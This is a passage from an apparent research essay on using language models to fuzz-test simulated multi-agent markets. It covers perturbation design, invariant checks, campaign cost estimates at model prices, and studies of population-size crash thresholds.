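Restarting also requires an exact copy of the earlier state. Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs, because some programs print different values each time. If a simulated market saves its state every turn, a larger share of its runs should be possible to rebuild.

### A market of 50 agents

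Suppose 50 agents trade used phones on a simulated platform for 40 turns, and each agent uses 3,000 tokens a turn. One run takes 6 million tokens, so writing a 2,000-token perturbation adds only 0.03%. By the cost inequality, a model's perturbations would need to be only 0.03% more likely to cause a failure than ones that take no tokens to write. In the comparison between Llama 3.1 and Csmith, the model's programs had to be about 11 times as likely as Csmith's to expose a failure.

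The perturbation adds proportionally more time than tokens, since the 50 agents can work in parallel. If each agent writes 300 of its 3,000 tokens per turn, it writes 12,000 over the whole run, and writing the perturbation at the same speed takes about a sixth as long. But the fuzzer writes the perturbation once and reuses it, so over 20 runs it adds less than 1% to the total time.

The seed is a saved copy of the market at turn 10, together with an ordinary notice from the platform: payments usually clear in one turn, but maintenance may delay today's by a turn. A model could change it in ways such as these:

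- Only the sellers receive the notice, so buyers see an unexplained delay.
- The delay grows to six turns, and a trader with a good reputation tells three buyers that the platform is short of cash.
- The notice adds that sellers may relist a phone while its payment is pending.

All three could happen on a real platform, and each names who would cause it. The rule about relisting even sounds helpful. Code then checks three invariants:

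- No seller has promised the same phone to two buyers at the end of any turn.
- Every buyer whose payment has cleared has the phone or a refund within five turns.
- In the last ten turns the market completes at least half as many sales as undisturbed runs complete on average.

The platform can check promises directly only if agents make them through a tool that records them. If sellers can promise a phone in an ordinary message, a model has to read the messages, and it will make some errors. The tester has to choose the threshold for sales and should do so before looking at any results.

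OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), who tracks prices on a blog, lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, and the frontier models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 each. The table is based on an assumed 5.4 million input and 0.6 million output tokens per run, with no discount for repeated input.

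| Model for the 50 agents | One run | 370 runs in each of two arms | Campaign of 4,220 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.84 | $620 | $3,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $16.80 | $12,400 | $71,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $67.20 | $49,700 | $284,000 |

The campaign in the last column screens 100 perturbations with 20 runs each, then tests the five most promising against a shared baseline with 370 runs per arm. Having Fable 5.2 write all 100 perturbations would cost about $8. Running the agents accounts for nearly all of the campaign's cost, so there is no reason to economise on the model that writes the perturbations.

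Shrinking a failure costs extra. Testing eight shortened versions costs about $200 on Luna if the failure is common enough that 30 runs of each are sufficient. If runs with the perturbation fail only 6% of the time, each of the eight comparisons takes 370 runs, and the total on Luna is about $2,500. Tracing one failed run with 331 restarts, each averaging half a run, would cost about $140 on Luna and $2,800 on Sol.

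These figures could be too low, because agents that reread their whole history use far more than 3,000 tokens by the last turn, and providers charge for hidden reasoning as output. Willison warns that prices per token are a poor guide to cost, since models differ greatly in how many tokens they use on the same problem. The figures could also be too high, because providers charge much less for input they have recently processed, and OpenAI also lists some rates at half the standard price.

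At these prices, a company could run such a campaign on a cheap model before each major release. With a frontier model, it would probably test fewer ideas. Low throughput is the main complaint against language models in compiler fuzzing, but it hardly matters here. The constraint is the number of repeats.

### Scale, realism and familiar hazards

Testing a simulated market with only 50 agents may miss crashes that happen with more. Wang and Saxena put between 0 and 800 agents into a simulated stock market and showed them a fake headline about an official investigation. Each agent's decisions were modeled on those that one of three language models had made in separate tests. With agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

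The fix is to test several population sizes and see whether the failure rate climbs. To keep this affordable, Wang and Saxena looked up each agent's decision in a table of the model's earlier answers. They checked the table by having a live model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decide for each agent in the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and 5 of 5 with 400, the same rates as with the table. This method works for agents that choose whether to buy, sell or hold, but a table can't imitate agents that haggle in their own words.

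The critical number also doesn't carry over to other markets. In a market ten times deeper, the crash needed about ten times as many agents. When each agent traded on its own schedule instead of a shared one, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still crashed it in 97%. Operators can use a simulation to learn that a threshold exists and what moves it, which is more useful to them than the number itself.

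Simulated agents may also behave differently from deployed ones. Reid and colleagues advise testers to configure them exactly as they will run in use, because adding a tool or rewording a prompt in effect makes a different agent. When Wang and Saxena replaced one shared prompt with five investor personalities, for example, DeepSeek's rate of selling on the headline fell from 100% to 67%, and crashes with 200 agents became rare.

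A system's code may not match its published description. Wang and Saxena audited the released code of seven trading systems and found that one, QuantAgent, lacked both the risk-control agent and the automatic loss limit described in its paper. A tester should therefore use the deployed code, and compare the undisturbed simulation with records of real use before trusting results from the disturbed one. That comparison can't cover events that have never happened, which are often the ones of interest.

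The hardest objection to answer is that a model may mainly propose hazards that people have already written about. ChatAFL did well on a familiar protocol and poorly on some industrial ones. For the industrial protocols, the tester could supply a specification, but no specification lists the ways a new kind of agent population can fail.

Known hazards are still worth testing, since a danger familiar in one setting may be untested in another. Wang and Saxena had their agents sell automatically after a 3% loss, an ordinary safety measure. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price then fell by more than half because each round of automatic selling pushed more agents past their loss limits. Writers on financial crashes have described this spiral for decades, so a language model could well have suggested testing for it, which would have helped a designer who had added the rule for safety.

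It is unknown whether models can go beyond that. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* leaves the direct comparison of its attacking agents with conventional stress tests to future work. One such comparison could build a weakness that no published text describes into a market's rules, then give a model, a rule-based search like U-Fuzz's, and a person who knows markets the same number of runs each to find it.
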